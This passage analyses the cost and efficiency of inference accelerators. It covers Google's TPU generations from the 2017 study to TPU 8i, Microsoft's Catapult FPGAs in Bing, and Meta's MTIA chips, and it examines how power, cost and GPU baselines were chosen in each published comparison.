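The second saving comes from rounding a trained model's weights to 8-bit integers. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and the savings on addition are larger. This lets the TPU fit 25 times as many multipliers as the Nvidia K80, a GPU of the same period, on a smaller chip. Models that need 16-bit numbers for both inputs and weights run at a quarter of the speed on the TPU.

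Control logic, the circuitry that works out which instruction to run next, takes up 2% of the TPU. It takes up 2% of the second TPU and 30% of a core in Intel's Skylake CPU, according to lecture slides from Stanford. A CPU uses this circuitry to guess what a program will do next and to reorder its steps, which makes the average program faster but makes running times vary. The TPU runs its steps in a fixed order, so a prediction takes nearly the same time on every run. That helps a service meet a limit on 99th-percentile latency.

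The grid works best when a model's dimensions fit it. One of Google's networks used a 600 by 600 matrix, which the chip had to split into nine blocks and processed in 18 microseconds. A 512 by 512 grid would have needed only four blocks, but each would have taken four times as long, or 32 microseconds in total. The problem remains on newer chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers, describes a model that leaves part of the grid multiplying zeros. Expert programming recovers some of the loss but doesn't match GPU performance, and changing the model's dimensions requires retraining it.

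### The 2017 study

Jouppi and colleagues ran six production networks on the TPU, the K80 GPU and an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU, all of which Google had in its data centres in 2015. The six networks represented 95% of Google's demand for neural-network inference and included RankBrain, the search-ranking model. The table gives the speed of one GPU or TPU chip relative to one Haswell chip.

| Network | K80 GPU | TPU |
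|---|---|---|
| Matrix layers, first model | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Matrix layers, second model | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Sequence network, first model | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Sequence network, second model | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Image-style network, first model | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Image-style network, second model | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average with equal weights (geometric mean) | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 |

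The weighted average uses each network type's share of the TPUs Google had deployed. It therefore also gives an estimate that Google would have needed about 29 Haswell chips to replace an average TPU.

The speedup varied widely between models. Sequence networks occupied 29% of the TPUs but ran only 1.2 to 3.5 times as fast on them as on a CPU. The weighted average speedup can reach 29.2 only if the first matrix-layer model occupied more than half of all the TPUs. A company with a different mix of models would have seen a very different speedup, perhaps as low as 1.2 times, judging by the table.

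### Deadlines and slow memory

For the first matrix-layer model, the application's developers required 99% of predictions to finish within 7 milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues measured how many predictions a second each chip could deliver with and without that limit.

| Chip | Within about 7 ms | Highest rate measured | Share of highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 | 42% |
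| K80 GPU | 13,461 | 36,465 | 37% |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 | 80% |

The CPU and GPU needed batches of 64 to reach their highest throughput, but a batch that large took the CPU 21.3 milliseconds and the GPU 8.3. This was too slow, so engineers had to cut the batch to 16. The TPU finished a batch of 200 in 7.0 milliseconds.

The TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU and 17 times as fast as the GPU within the response-time limit, but 21 and 8 times as fast without it. About half of its advantage on this model therefore came from the deadline, so work without a deadline, such as scoring examples overnight to train a smaller model, would have gained much less from the chip.

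Even at 225,000 predictions a second, the TPU left most of its arithmetic capacity idle because its memory was slow. Each weight is one byte, and each prediction in a batch uses it once, so with a batch of 200 the grid does about 200 multiplications for every byte the chip fetches. It could do about 1,350 in the time it takes to fetch that byte, so it should be about 15% busy, and the measured figure was 12.5%. A larger batch would have used the grid better but missed the deadline.

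The TPU averaged 23% of its peak speed across the six networks. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a TPU with the K80's faster memory and found that it would have been 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast, including time spent communicating with the server. The change would have added about 10 watts per chip. They blamed the 15-month schedule for the slower memory. A bigger grid or faster clock would have done little for the matrix-layer and sequence models, which made up 90% of the TPU's work.

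### Work per watt

Cost depends on power as well as speed, so the study also compared the servers' rated power. A Haswell server has two CPU chips and is rated at 504 watts. A TPU server adds four TPUs, which raises the rating to 861 watts. On the equal-weight average, the four TPUs do 29 times as much work as the two CPUs for 1.7 times the power, so the TPU server does 17 times as much work per watt. On the average weighted by use, it does 34 times as much. A server with eight K80 chips is rated at 1,838 watts and does only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much work per watt as the CPU server.

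The study's best-known result, 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, leaves out the power of the host server. With the 504 watts for the host's two CPUs subtracted, the TPUs deliver 41 to 83 times the CPU server's performance per watt. Google used that measure to justify building the chip, and Jouppi and colleagues repeated the figures of 30 and 80 in their 2026 retrospective without mentioning the subtraction. Leaving out the host makes sense if it would be there anyway, doing other work. The lower range, 17 to 34, applies to a platform that buys a new server for every four TPUs.

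### Power as a stand-in for cost

Google did not publish what it pays for chips because the price depends on negotiations with suppliers. Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt instead of performance per total cost of ownership (TCO), reasoning that power and TCO rise together. In a 2021 paper on TPUv4i, a later inference chip, Google reported that the correlation between power and TCO was 0.99 across five chips and 0.88 across fifteen.

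A correlation of 0.99 means that power accounts for about 98% of the variation in TCO, and 0.88 means about 77%. The 0.88 figure comes from the larger group, which is the better test for a buyer comparing unlike chips. Only Google can check either figure, because the underlying costs are secret.

Power and cost would not be interchangeable measures even if they were perfectly correlated. Suppose every chip cost $10,000 plus $20 for each watt of rated power. A 75-watt chip would cost $11,500 and a 300-watt chip $16,000. The correlation would be 1, but the 300-watt chip would use four times the power and cost only 1.4 times as much. The 75-watt chip would therefore look almost three times as good relative to the 300-watt chip when compared by power as when compared by cost.

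This error matters less for whole servers than for bare chips, because the TPU server's power was only 1.7 times the CPU server's. If a TPU server had cost three times as much as a CPU server, its advantage would have been 10 to 19 times per dollar instead of 17 to 34. Jouppi, the chip's designer, said in 2025 that the first TPU had delivered more than ten times the performance per TCO of the alternatives at the time. That is the only direct statement about its cost, and it is compatible with either range, though he gave no supporting data. Power would have to be a very poor stand-in for cost to reverse the result.

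Rated power can also mislead because chips seldom draw it. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes*, a 2022 paper about supercomputers, warns against comparing machines by a processor's rated power, partly because the rest of the machine uses power too. Google avoided part of the problem by rating whole servers, but when busy, its CPU server drew 90% of its rated power, the GPU server 54% and the TPU server 45%. With measured power, the TPU server would have done about 34 to 69 times as much work per watt as the CPU server, double the published range. However, a data centre has to provide power and cooling for the rated figure, and Google argued that this drives much of the cost.

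The stand-in probably suits Google better than most buyers. Google designs its own chips and has them made through the chip company Broadcom, so it pays a much lower profit margin on them, as the research firm SemiAnalysis points out. Power and networking therefore make up more of its total cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that each TPU costs Google about $5,000. For a company paying Nvidia's prices, the purchase price can outweigh all other costs.

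Other researchers have also used power ratings to estimate cost, for chips where this is harder to justify. *IANUS* (2024) proposes an accelerator that does some of its arithmetic inside memory chips, and estimates its cost from an assumed rating of 120 watts, against 400 for Nvidia's A100. By that estimate, two of the devices are 3.9 times as cost-efficient as one A100. But this implies that the pair does only about 2.3 times the work of one A100, so if each device cost as much as an A100, the pair would be less than 1.2 times as cost-efficient.

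### Objections to the 2017 comparison

The choice of the K80 was the easiest part of the comparison to criticize, because by the time the study appeared Nvidia was selling the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 250 watts. Google replied that the P40 had not been available in early 2015, when it was deploying TPUs, and that nobody knew how much of its peak speed the P40 could reach within a 7-millisecond response-time limit. Google added that faster memory would have tripled the TPU's performance.

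The reply is fair about the choice Google had at the time, since it could not have bought a P40 instead. But the comparison also shows how quickly a custom chip's lead can shrink. At peak, the TPU could do 66 times as many operations per rated watt as a K80 chip, but only about 6.5 times as many as the P40. Most of that tenfold difference came within about two years, partly because the P40 was made with a newer process and could use 8-bit numbers.

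The CPU results had a similar weakness. The TPU ran 8-bit integers while the CPU ran floating-point numbers, because writing efficient 8-bit code for the CPU was a lot of work. Google had done it for one network, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that if the others had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt, excluding the host server, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24. The same adjustment cuts the whole-server lead from 17–34 times to roughly 5–10. That lower range is probably the best estimate of the hardware's own contribution, though Google would have had to pay engineers to write the 8-bit code.

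Google also switched off the K80's faster clock setting, known as Boost mode, because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards in each server. In a test on one network, Boost mode raised performance by a factor of 1.4 and power by a factor of 1.3, which suggests that switching it off had little effect on performance per watt.

Another objection is that Google chose which of its networks to move to TPUs, so the study covered work that engineers had already found worth moving. Google responded that its data centres actually ran the six networks, whereas most academic work on accelerators at the time tested image networks, which made up 5% of its TPU use. In tests with the Fathom benchmark set, GPUs had been much faster than CPUs at inference. Google attributed the difference to Fathom's four-core CPU, unoptimised code and lack of a time limit.

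That defence holds for Google in 2016 but not for today's recommendation models. The six networks had between 5 million and 100 million weights, so the largest took about 100 MB at 8 bits per weight. Meta's 2025 ranking models are at least a thousand times as large and would not have fitted in the first TPU's 8 GB of memory.

The TPU also used energy inefficiently at low load. On one of the image-style networks, it drew 88% of its full power at 10% load, compared with 66% for the GPU and 56% for the CPU. At that load, each prediction took 8.8 times as much energy on the TPU as it did at full load, against 5.6 times on the CPU, so the TPU's energy advantage over the CPU shrank by more than a third. Jouppi and colleagues said the short schedule left no time for energy-saving features. The effect on total cost was smaller, since electricity is a minor part of it and the TPU drew only 40 watts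 at full load.

### What Google changed for TPUv4i

Google built the second and third TPUs to train models as well as run them, then released TPUv4i in 2020 for inference alone. The 2021 paper sets out ten lessons from the earlier chips, several of them about cost.

The first is to design for total cost of ownership (TCO) over the chip's life instead of its purchase price. Google calculates TCO over three years and found that the accelerator's price can be under 25% of an inference system's TCO. At 25%, halving the chip's price would save 12.5% of the total. A larger chip that cost 20% more and ran 30% faster would raise the total by 5% and deliver about 24% more work per dollar. If the chip were 80% of the total, as it was for the GPU in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the larger chip would deliver about 12% more work per dollar.

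This helps explain why Google gave 28% of TPUv4i's area to 128 MB of extra on-chip memory, which reduces the need to read from slower memory outside the chip. Google chose 128 MB because more would add little speed. These details come from *TPUv4/4i*, notes by maxzcl that quote the paper at length.

Google's models were growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year in both memory and arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues say that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and deploy. If it then serves for three years, its last models will come five to six years after design began and, at that growth rate, will be 8 to 11 times as large as those its designers started from. Some models grow much faster, as one of Meta's ad models did, so even a chip designed with ample room for growth can become too small.

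The first TPU's 8-bit numbers also reduced the quality of predictions. When Google began the project, developers said they would accept a 1% loss of quality in exchange for the savings. By the time the chip arrived they had changed their minds, according to the paper as quoted by maxzcl, perhaps because the models had improved. One extra percentage point of error raises an error rate of 40% by 2.5%, but it raises an error rate of 12% by over 8%. In an ad system, where even a 0.1% change in revenue matters, the loss would be unacceptable on most models. TPUv4i therefore supports both 8-bit integers and floating-point numbers, and developers choose which to use.

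Platforms place inference chips in data centres around the world to answer quickly, and many of those sites cannot easily provide liquid cooling. Google therefore designed TPUv4i for air cooling, as InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* (2022) explains. The chip also had to hold several models at once, because sharing a chip among services lowers cost and delay.

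### SparseCore and embedding tables

Training TPUs use small separate cores called SparseCores for table lookups, which Google did not describe publicly until 2023. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's ad models score ads for billions of queries a day and have to answer well over 100,000 requests a second. One model's tables can total several terabytes, so Google spreads them over many chips.

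Each SparseCore has 16 units that can handle several memory reads at once. A unit fetches the rows needed for a prediction, adds them together and passes the result on while the grid keeps computing. Links between the chips let a SparseCore read rows stored on other chips. SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and use about 5% of its power.

Jouppi and colleagues report that SparseCores, the parts of a TPU v4 chip that look up embeddings, speed up embedding-heavy models by five to seven times. They compared keeping the embedding tables in the TPUs' memory, where SparseCores do the lookups, with keeping them in the memory of the host CPUs. Both setups used TPU v4, so the result is not a speedup over GPUs. In the same tests, 128 TPU v4 chips trained one production recommendation model 3.1 times as fast as 128 chips of the previous generation, and 30 times as fast as a system with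 576 CPUs.

On that model, the SparseCores sat idle for about a quarter of each training step while the matrix grid finished. An automated search moved some of the model's work from the matrix layers to the tables, which raised overall speed by more than 10%. Google says that a team of more than ten experts would historically have needed about half a year to achieve the same gain. A company that designs both the model and the chip can tune the model this closely, but a model tuned for TPUs may run worse on other hardware.

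All of these results come from training. Serving does the same lookups but never updates the tables, and it must return each prediction by a deadline, so the gain for live ads could be larger or smaller.

The 2023 paper also compares TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100 on two public training benchmarks, using equal numbers of chips. On the language model BERT, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast and the A100 used 1.9 times as much power. On an image network, the TPU was 1.67 times as fast and the A100 used 1.3 times as much power. TPU v4 therefore did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both. This lead is much smaller than the first TPU's 14 to 16 times over the K80, as one would expect after GPU makers started designing for neural networks too.

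Critics again asked why Google had not chosen a newer GPU for the comparison, since Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022. Google answered that it writes about systems after they have been in service, and that the main cloud companies were not yet offering the H100. It added that the A100 and TPU v4 both dated from 2020 and used the same generation of manufacturing. SemiAnalysis was unconvinced and in 2023 called some of Google's chip-level claims "disingenuous", though it also judged that Google had an advantage over Microsoft and Amazon in performance relative to total cost of ownership.

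Part of any chip's improvement comes from newer manufacturing. TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3, and Google attributed about 40% of that improvement to smaller transistors. Nvidia can buy the same manufacturing, so a custom chip's lasting advantage has to come from other improvements.

### Ironwood

Google released Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in 2025. The table shows how arithmetic and memory have changed. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the bytes a chip can fetch from main memory for every thousand operations at peak speed. The arithmetic figures are for 16-bit numbers, except for the first TPU, which used 8-bit integers.

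| Chip | Year | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory speed (GB a second) | Bytes per thousand operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | 92 | 34 | 0.4 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 15 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 7 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 275 | 1,200 | 4 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 6 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 3 |

The first TPU's worst weakness was slow memory. Google fixed this by moving to high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Since 2017, though, the chips' arithmetic speed has grown 50-fold and their memory speed only tenfold. Ironwood's SparseCores, which handle table lookups, are 2.4 times as fast as those of TPU v5p, while its peak arithmetic speed is five times as high. Recommendation models with large tables have therefore probably gained much less from Ironwood than language models have.

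Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood offers about six times the peak performance per rated watt of TPU v5p. That figure counts operations on 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Ironwood does twice as fast as 16-bit ones and TPU v5p does no faster. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the improvement is about 2.8 times. The paper also reports that carbon emissions from electricity per operation performed in production improved 3.7 times. This is better evidence than the peak figure because it includes the time chips spend idle or waiting for data.

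Operators can also get more from chips they already own. Google Cloud reports that total emissions per operation on Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, fell by 20% between October 2024 and January 2026, and it credits software for part of the drop. A comparison of two generations measured a year apart can therefore mix improvements in the hardware with improvements in how Google runs it.

The reason for measuring performance per watt has also changed. In 2017 it was a substitute for a cost that Google would not publish. According to the 2026 paper, performance per watt now ranks above performance per TCO because new data centres have trouble getting enough electricity. At a site limited to 100 megawatts, a chip that does twice as much work per watt lets a platform answer twice as many requests, which may be worthwhile even if each prediction costs more.

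### TPU 8i

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat claims that TPU 8i gives 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, Ironwood. That would cut the cost of the same work by 44%, which is also the saving Meta reports for its MTIA chip, but Meta compared its chip with GPUs.

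The announcement gives no workload, batch size or latency limit for the claim. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the 80% is a target for services that need very fast responses, especially those running extremely large mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of the network for each token. Google Cloud simply claims 80% better performance per dollar "for inference".

The design of TPU 8i also suggests that it is meant for language models. It has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, and Google sized that memory to hold the intermediate results a language model keeps while writing an answer. It also has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory and twice the bandwidth between chips. The larger on-chip memory should help with embedding tables too, by holding the most popular rows, but Google has not said how much faster TPU 8i runs ranking or ad models, so the 80% figure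 may not apply to them.

Vahdat also claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If both claims hold for the same work, comparing the chips by power would overstate the gain in performance per dollar by only about 11%. For two chips from the same designer, made a year apart, power seems to be a good substitute for cost, which fits the high correlation Google found among five chips in 2021.

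Google has since added two more systems, TPU 8i Max for models that read very long inputs and TPU 8tx for confidential inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says this is the first time Google has introduced four TPU systems in one year. Google's earlier simulations favoured one design for many models. But several designs become affordable as volume grows, and outside customers now add to Google's own demand.

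Those customers make "performance per dollar" harder to interpret. A company renting TPUs pays Google's rental price, which Google can change without changing the chip. For Google's own search and ads, the relevant figure is total cost of ownership, which none of its TPU papers gives in dollars. Outsiders have begun to test the chips, and in September 2026 SemiAnalysis found that TPUs were cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs for language models at the same response speed, although Nvidia's chips were faster across most of the range.

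## Ranking chips in production at Meta and Microsoft

Google's published comparisons mostly use power as a stand-in for cost. Microsoft and Meta have each reported how a ranking accelerator changed the total cost of ownership of their servers, and both tested the hardware with ranking software from real services.

### Microsoft's reprogrammable chips in Bing

Microsoft used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. FPGAs run at lower clock speeds than ordinary processors, but a company can load a new circuit when its ranking method changes, and it avoids the fixed cost of designing its own chip. *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services* (Putnam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2014) describes Catapult, a project in which Microsoft put an FPGA card in each of 1,632 servers and used the cards to rank pages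 for its search engine, Bing.

A ring of eight FPGAs in neighbouring servers, wired directly to one another, scored each page. A server's CPU first fetched the page and marked where the words of the query appeared. One FPGA then calculated up to 4,484 features, such as how often each query word occurred, using 43 small circuits that all read the same stream of data at once. Two more FPGAs combined the features with thousands of formulas, one compressed the results, and three ran the machine-learned model that produced the score. The eighth was a spare. The target time for each stage was 8 millionths of a second.

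With the cards, each server ranked 95% more pages than with software alone, within Bing's limit on 95th-percentile latency. At the same load, the cards cut that latency by 29%. They raised a server's power use by about 10% and its total cost of ownership by no more than 30%, so the cost per ranked page fell by at least a third.

That saving assumes that every card had ranking work to do, but only 672 of the 1,632 servers ran the ranking service. If the other cards had sat idle, all the cards would have cost as much as 490 servers and replaced 638, saving about 11%. Microsoft equipped every server anyway because identical machines are easier to manage and other services could use the cards. An earlier prototype put six FPGAs on one large card that several servers shared, which wasted capacity whenever a service needed fewer than six.

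Putnam and colleagues compared the FPGAs only with CPUs. They considered GPUs but thought these drew too much power for Microsoft's servers and might run the feature stage badly. Engineers had to write the circuits by hand, which Putnam and colleagues called a major long-term challenge. Hernandez (2014) reported that Microsoft planned to bring the system to Bing in 2015.

### Facebook's first accelerators

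Facebook began with small, low-power accelerator cards. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a server node with one CPU and six cards, each with 16 GB of memory and a power draw of about 13 watts. The node could run a recommendation model with five times the arithmetic and twice the parameters of the models then in use, within the same 100-millisecond limit. *Meta Custom Silicon* (Patel and Wong, 2023) reports that the company relied heavily on an Intel inference chip for a time but soon moved to GPUs.

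Meta started work on its own chip, the first MTIA, in 2020 and planned a full rollout in 2022. By then the chip looked less viable, and the company decided not to use it widely, Joshi reports in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. In Meta's tests, it did well on small recommendation models but worse than the alternatives on large ones. Meta did not name the GPU in those tests. Patel and Wong asked around and concluded that it was probably from an old Nvidia generation. They wrote that newer GPUs would beat the chip on performance per watt in most workloads.

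The server as a whole was also much less efficient than the chip alone. Each chip used about 25 watts and could do about 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. A server with 12 of them drew 780 watts, of which the accelerators used only about 300, so it could do only 1.6 trillion operations a second per watt. Meta put 24 chips in each server of the next generation, partly to spread the cost of the CPUs, memory and network over more accelerators.

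### How MTIA 2i avoids expensive memory

Data-centre GPUs and recent TPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but costly and power-hungry. Meta's second chip, MTIA 2i, instead uses LPDDR, a cheaper, low-power memory also used in phones. To make up for the lower speed, Meta put 256 MB of very fast memory on the chip, twice as much as on the first MTIA.

MTIA 2i's on-chip memory can deliver 2.7 TB a second, 13 times the LPDDR's rate of about 0.2 TB. For every thousand 16-bit operations at peak speed, the chip can fetch about 15 bytes from on-chip memory but only 1.2 from LPDDR. Google's Ironwood can fetch about 3 bytes from its HBM for the same number of operations. MTIA 2i therefore runs fast only if most of the data it needs is already on the chip.

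Many ranking models meet that condition. Their weights outside the embedding tables are small, and the chip can reuse them for every candidate in a batch. Coburn and colleagues found that on-chip memory held more than 95% of the data for the matrix layers and served about half of the embedding lookups.

A larger batch keeps the multipliers busier, but the model's intermediate results grow with the number of candidates. If each candidate needed 100 KB for these results, a batch of about 2,500 would fill the on-chip memory, and the chip would have to move data to and from LPDDR. Meta's software tests several batch sizes on recorded traffic and picks the best. It also divides the on-chip memory between intermediate results and a cache for weights.

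Some layers are too big to keep on the chip. One has 109 MB of weights, which take 0.04 milliseconds to read from on-chip memory and 0.53 milliseconds from off-chip LPDDR memory. Meta's engineers had the chip fetch the next block of weights while it was still computing with the current one. That and related changes cut latency by 45%.

### The live test against GPUs

Meta built its serving software so that the same trained model could run on either MTIA 2i or GPUs. The system prepares a version of each model for each type of chip, then splits live user traffic between the two versions in the same data-centre regions so that both receive similar requests. Engineers compared speed, error rates and prediction accuracy, as well as business results such as ad revenue.

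Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i met its latency limits, gave predictions of comparable quality and reduced total cost of ownership by an average of 44% for the models Meta had launched on it. They publish cost ratios for nine production models but no revenue results, so outsiders cannot check the claim about quality.

Even a small loss of quality would cancel much of the saving. Suppose Meta replaced 100,000 GPUs, each with a TCO of $40,000 over four years, and cut that cost by 44%. It would save $440 million a year. Losing 0.1% of ad revenue, at the 2026 rate, would cost about $238 million a year, over half of the saving. Meta therefore needed the two versions to match very closely, which explains why it compared even the distribution of predicted values.

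### Where the 44% comes from

The table gives Coburn and colleagues' results for the nine models. A ratio of 2 means that MTIA 2i did twice as much work per dollar, or per watt, as the GPU. The saving is calculated from the cost ratio.

| Model | Operations per candidate (millions) | Performance per TCO, relative to GPU | TCO saving | Performance per watt, relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
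| Simple 2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| Simple 3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| Simple 4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| Simple 5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| Complex 1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| Complex 2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Complex 3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| Complex 4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |
| Plain average | | 1.67 | 39% | 0.99 |

MTIA 2i was cheaper for all nine, but the unweighted average saving is 39%, or 40% if calculated from the average ratio of 1.67. A 44% saving would require a ratio of about 1.79.

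Meta most likely arrived at 44% by giving more weight to the models that use the most hardware, which is the right way to calculate the total money saved. For that weighting to produce 44%, the three models with the largest savings would have to account for about two-thirds of the GPU cost of all nine. That is plausible because Meta spends the most tuning effort on its most important models. The average may also cover models missing from the table or include gains that appeared only in live use. If live use raised the ratios in the table by 7%, the saving would be 44%. Coburn and colleagues do not explain the weighting.

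The safer rough estimate of the savings on a typical model is 39%. With that figure, a company in the earlier break-even example would have to replace about 32,000 accelerators instead of 28,000.

On average, MTIA 2i did the same work per watt as the GPU. For every model in the table, the cost ratio is about 1.7 times the power ratio, which implies that each watt of MTIA capacity cost Meta about 40% less to own than a watt of GPU capacity. Almost all of the saving therefore came from cheaper hardware, probably because Meta avoided HBM and a GPU maker's profit margin. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

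If Meta had used power as a stand-in for cost, as Google did in 2017, it would have found no advantage for MTIA 2i over GPUs. In a data centre short of electricity, MTIA 2i would let Meta answer about as many requests as the GPUs would, at lower cost.

The differences between models partly reflect how much engineering time each received. The third complex model ran well because its engineers had shaped it to fit the on-chip memory. Meta spent more time on the first because it earned far more revenue than the second and fourth. The first also used so little memory that it could run in batches of about 2,000, the largest batches of any complex model. The second needed a lot of work from the server's CPU.

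### Moving a major ads model from GPUs

One of Meta's top five recommendation models, which brings in a significant share of its ad revenue, at first had half the GPU's performance per TCO on MTIA 2i, so serving it on Meta's own chip would have cost twice as much. About eight months later, Coburn and colleagues report, it had 1.8 times the GPU's performance per TCO. The table gives 1.7 for what appears to be the same model, so the final saving was between 41% and 44%.

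The model's arithmetic grew almost sevenfold over those months, so engineers had to tune it for the chip while it was changing. They made four kinds of change:

- They merged operations. Hundreds of small normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, became a few large ones, so the chip spent less time starting jobs. Choosing better low-level code for each matrix layer halved the latency of the main network.
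- They turned down a design that did not suit the chip. One proposal would have tripled the number of embedding inputs to the main network. Throughput fell 90% in tests because the intermediate results no longer fitted in on-chip memory. Two extra layers improved predictions by a similar amount and did fit.
- They delayed copying the user's information for every ad until the model needed it, which raised throughput by 17%.
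- They merged two kinds of table lookup into one job, so the main network waited less often.

The 90% fall is close to what you would expect from the 13-fold gap in memory speed if nearly all the traffic had moved to LPDDR. A small change to a model can therefore eliminate the chip's cost advantage, so model designers have to know the chip's memory limits.

The comparison may also have been unfair to GPUs, because delaying the copies is not specific to MTIA. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea on GPUs and reported saving about a third of the capacity for ranking. If Meta's GPU version of the ads model did not receive the same improvements, part of the gain came from better software that would have helped GPUs too. On the other hand, the first comparison was unfair to MTIA 2i, because the model was originally tuned for GPUs.

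Meta can't spend eight months on every model, so its software now picks batch sizes, memory settings and low-level code automatically. Coburn and colleagues say the results match or beat earlier manual tuning.

### Why small chips waste less

Meta's recommendation models need from about 10 million to over a billion operations per candidate, and from a few gigabytes to 100 gigabytes of memory. The largest GPUs can run all of them, but Meta found they were not the most efficient choice. Meta assigns whole chips to each model, and each MTIA 2i does about a third of a GPU's work.

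A model might need the equivalent of 1.1 GPUs in the evening and 0.4 at night. It would occupy two GPUs in the evening and one at night, or four MTIA 2i chips in the evening and two at night. Those chips are equivalent to 1.3 and 0.7 GPUs, a third less capacity in both cases.

Rounding up to a whole chip wastes half a chip on average. A platform that runs 300 models in each of ten regions would therefore waste about 1,500 GPUs, or 1,500 MTIA chips, which do the work of 500 GPUs. Smaller chips help most when a platform has many small models, and the saving from rounding is negligible for a model that fills 1,000 GPUs.

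Live results support the argument. MTIA 2i's performance per TCO and per watt was 5% to 90% better in production than in tests that replayed recorded traffic. Coburn and colleagues attribute part of this to variable load, but they do not separate its effect from the chip's other advantages, so the results can't show how large that effect is. Running several models on one GPU would also reduce the waste, but the models would then compete for memory and might miss their deadlines.

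Small chips have drawbacks. The ads model above needed two chips because its tables did not fit on one. A server with 24 chips can also run short of main-memory bandwidth when running the simplest models, since every chip needs a constant supply of inputs. Meta eased this by sending inputs as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which halved the traffic.

### Memory errors and other costs

LPDDR lacks built-in error correction, the extra bits that let a memory chip detect and repair a flipped bit, and Meta could not measure how much this mattered until it had many chips running. MTIA 2i can correct errors in its memory controller, but this slows the chip down. Meta hoped to leave the feature off, since a single wrong prediction among billions does little harm.

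In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors, usually on one card per server. Engineers then deliberately flipped bits to test the effects. Errors in a table's index, a table row or certain bits of a weight could ruin the output, sometimes with high probability. The engineers considered protecting only the sensitive regions of memory, but found it hard to settle the trade-off between speed and safety. Checking the data in software was too slow. The product teams already had alarms for problems such as a sudden fall in ad revenue, but so many errors would have overwhelmed the staff who respond to the alarms.

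Meta turned on error correction for the cheaper memory. This reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. The 44% saving already includes this loss. Without it, the saving would have been about 50% to 52%.

Meta tested about 3,000 chips and found that they could run at 1.35 GHz instead of the planned 1.1 GHz with almost no increase in failures. This raised throughput by 5% to 20%, which roughly made up for the throughput lost to error correction. The gain was smaller than the 23% increase in clock speed, probably because the memory outside the chip did not get faster. After six months in production, Meta also cut the power it set aside for each rack by nearly 40%, so the same building can hold more servers.

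A more serious fault appeared in stress tests in 2024. Under certain heavy loads, about 1% of the test servers lost contact with a chip, as did about 0.1% of the production servers running certain models. A controller on the chip was waiting for data from the server's memory, while that data was stuck behind other traffic waiting for the controller. Engineers fixed this with a firmware update that moved the controller's data into on-chip memory. Coburn and colleagues say a similar fix usually takes much longer on GPUs, for which Meta could deploy only one or two firmware updates a year.

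Some of the hardware also went largely unused. MTIA 2i multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but converting between the formats cut the speedup to about 1.6 times on large layers. Converting only the layers that tolerate rounding usually sped up a whole model by just a few percent, so most models stayed at 16 bits. A feature that skips weights equal to zero could have doubled the speed again, but it made predictions worse.

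### Limits of the comparison

Coburn and colleagues never name the GPU. The comparison servers use Grand Teton, a design Meta introduced in 2022, so the GPUs probably date from about then or later. A newer GPU that did 1.5 times as much work per dollar would reduce MTIA 2i's average advantage from 1.79 to 1.19 times, and the saving from 44% to 16%. Patel and Wong made a similar objection to the figures for the first MTIA.

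Meta also measured its own chip, and the 44% saving covers only the models it chose to launch on MTIA 2i. Models that fit badly stayed on GPUs. The result is good evidence that the chip is cheaper for the work Meta gives it, since the company had to pay for any mistake, but it does not show that Meta would save 44% by moving everything. Coburn and colleagues also do not say whether TCO includes the cost of designing the chip. By March 2026, though, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, so the design cost was spread over far more chips than the 85,000 in the earlier break-even example.

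Complex models are harder for the chip to run because more of their data has to come from LPDDR. The paper describes 2 billion operations per candidate as unattainable in one passage, but later says the chip should handle at least that many. The chip did run sequence models that need over 10 billion, but only with small batches. Meta serves its much larger Adaptive Ranking Model on GPUs.

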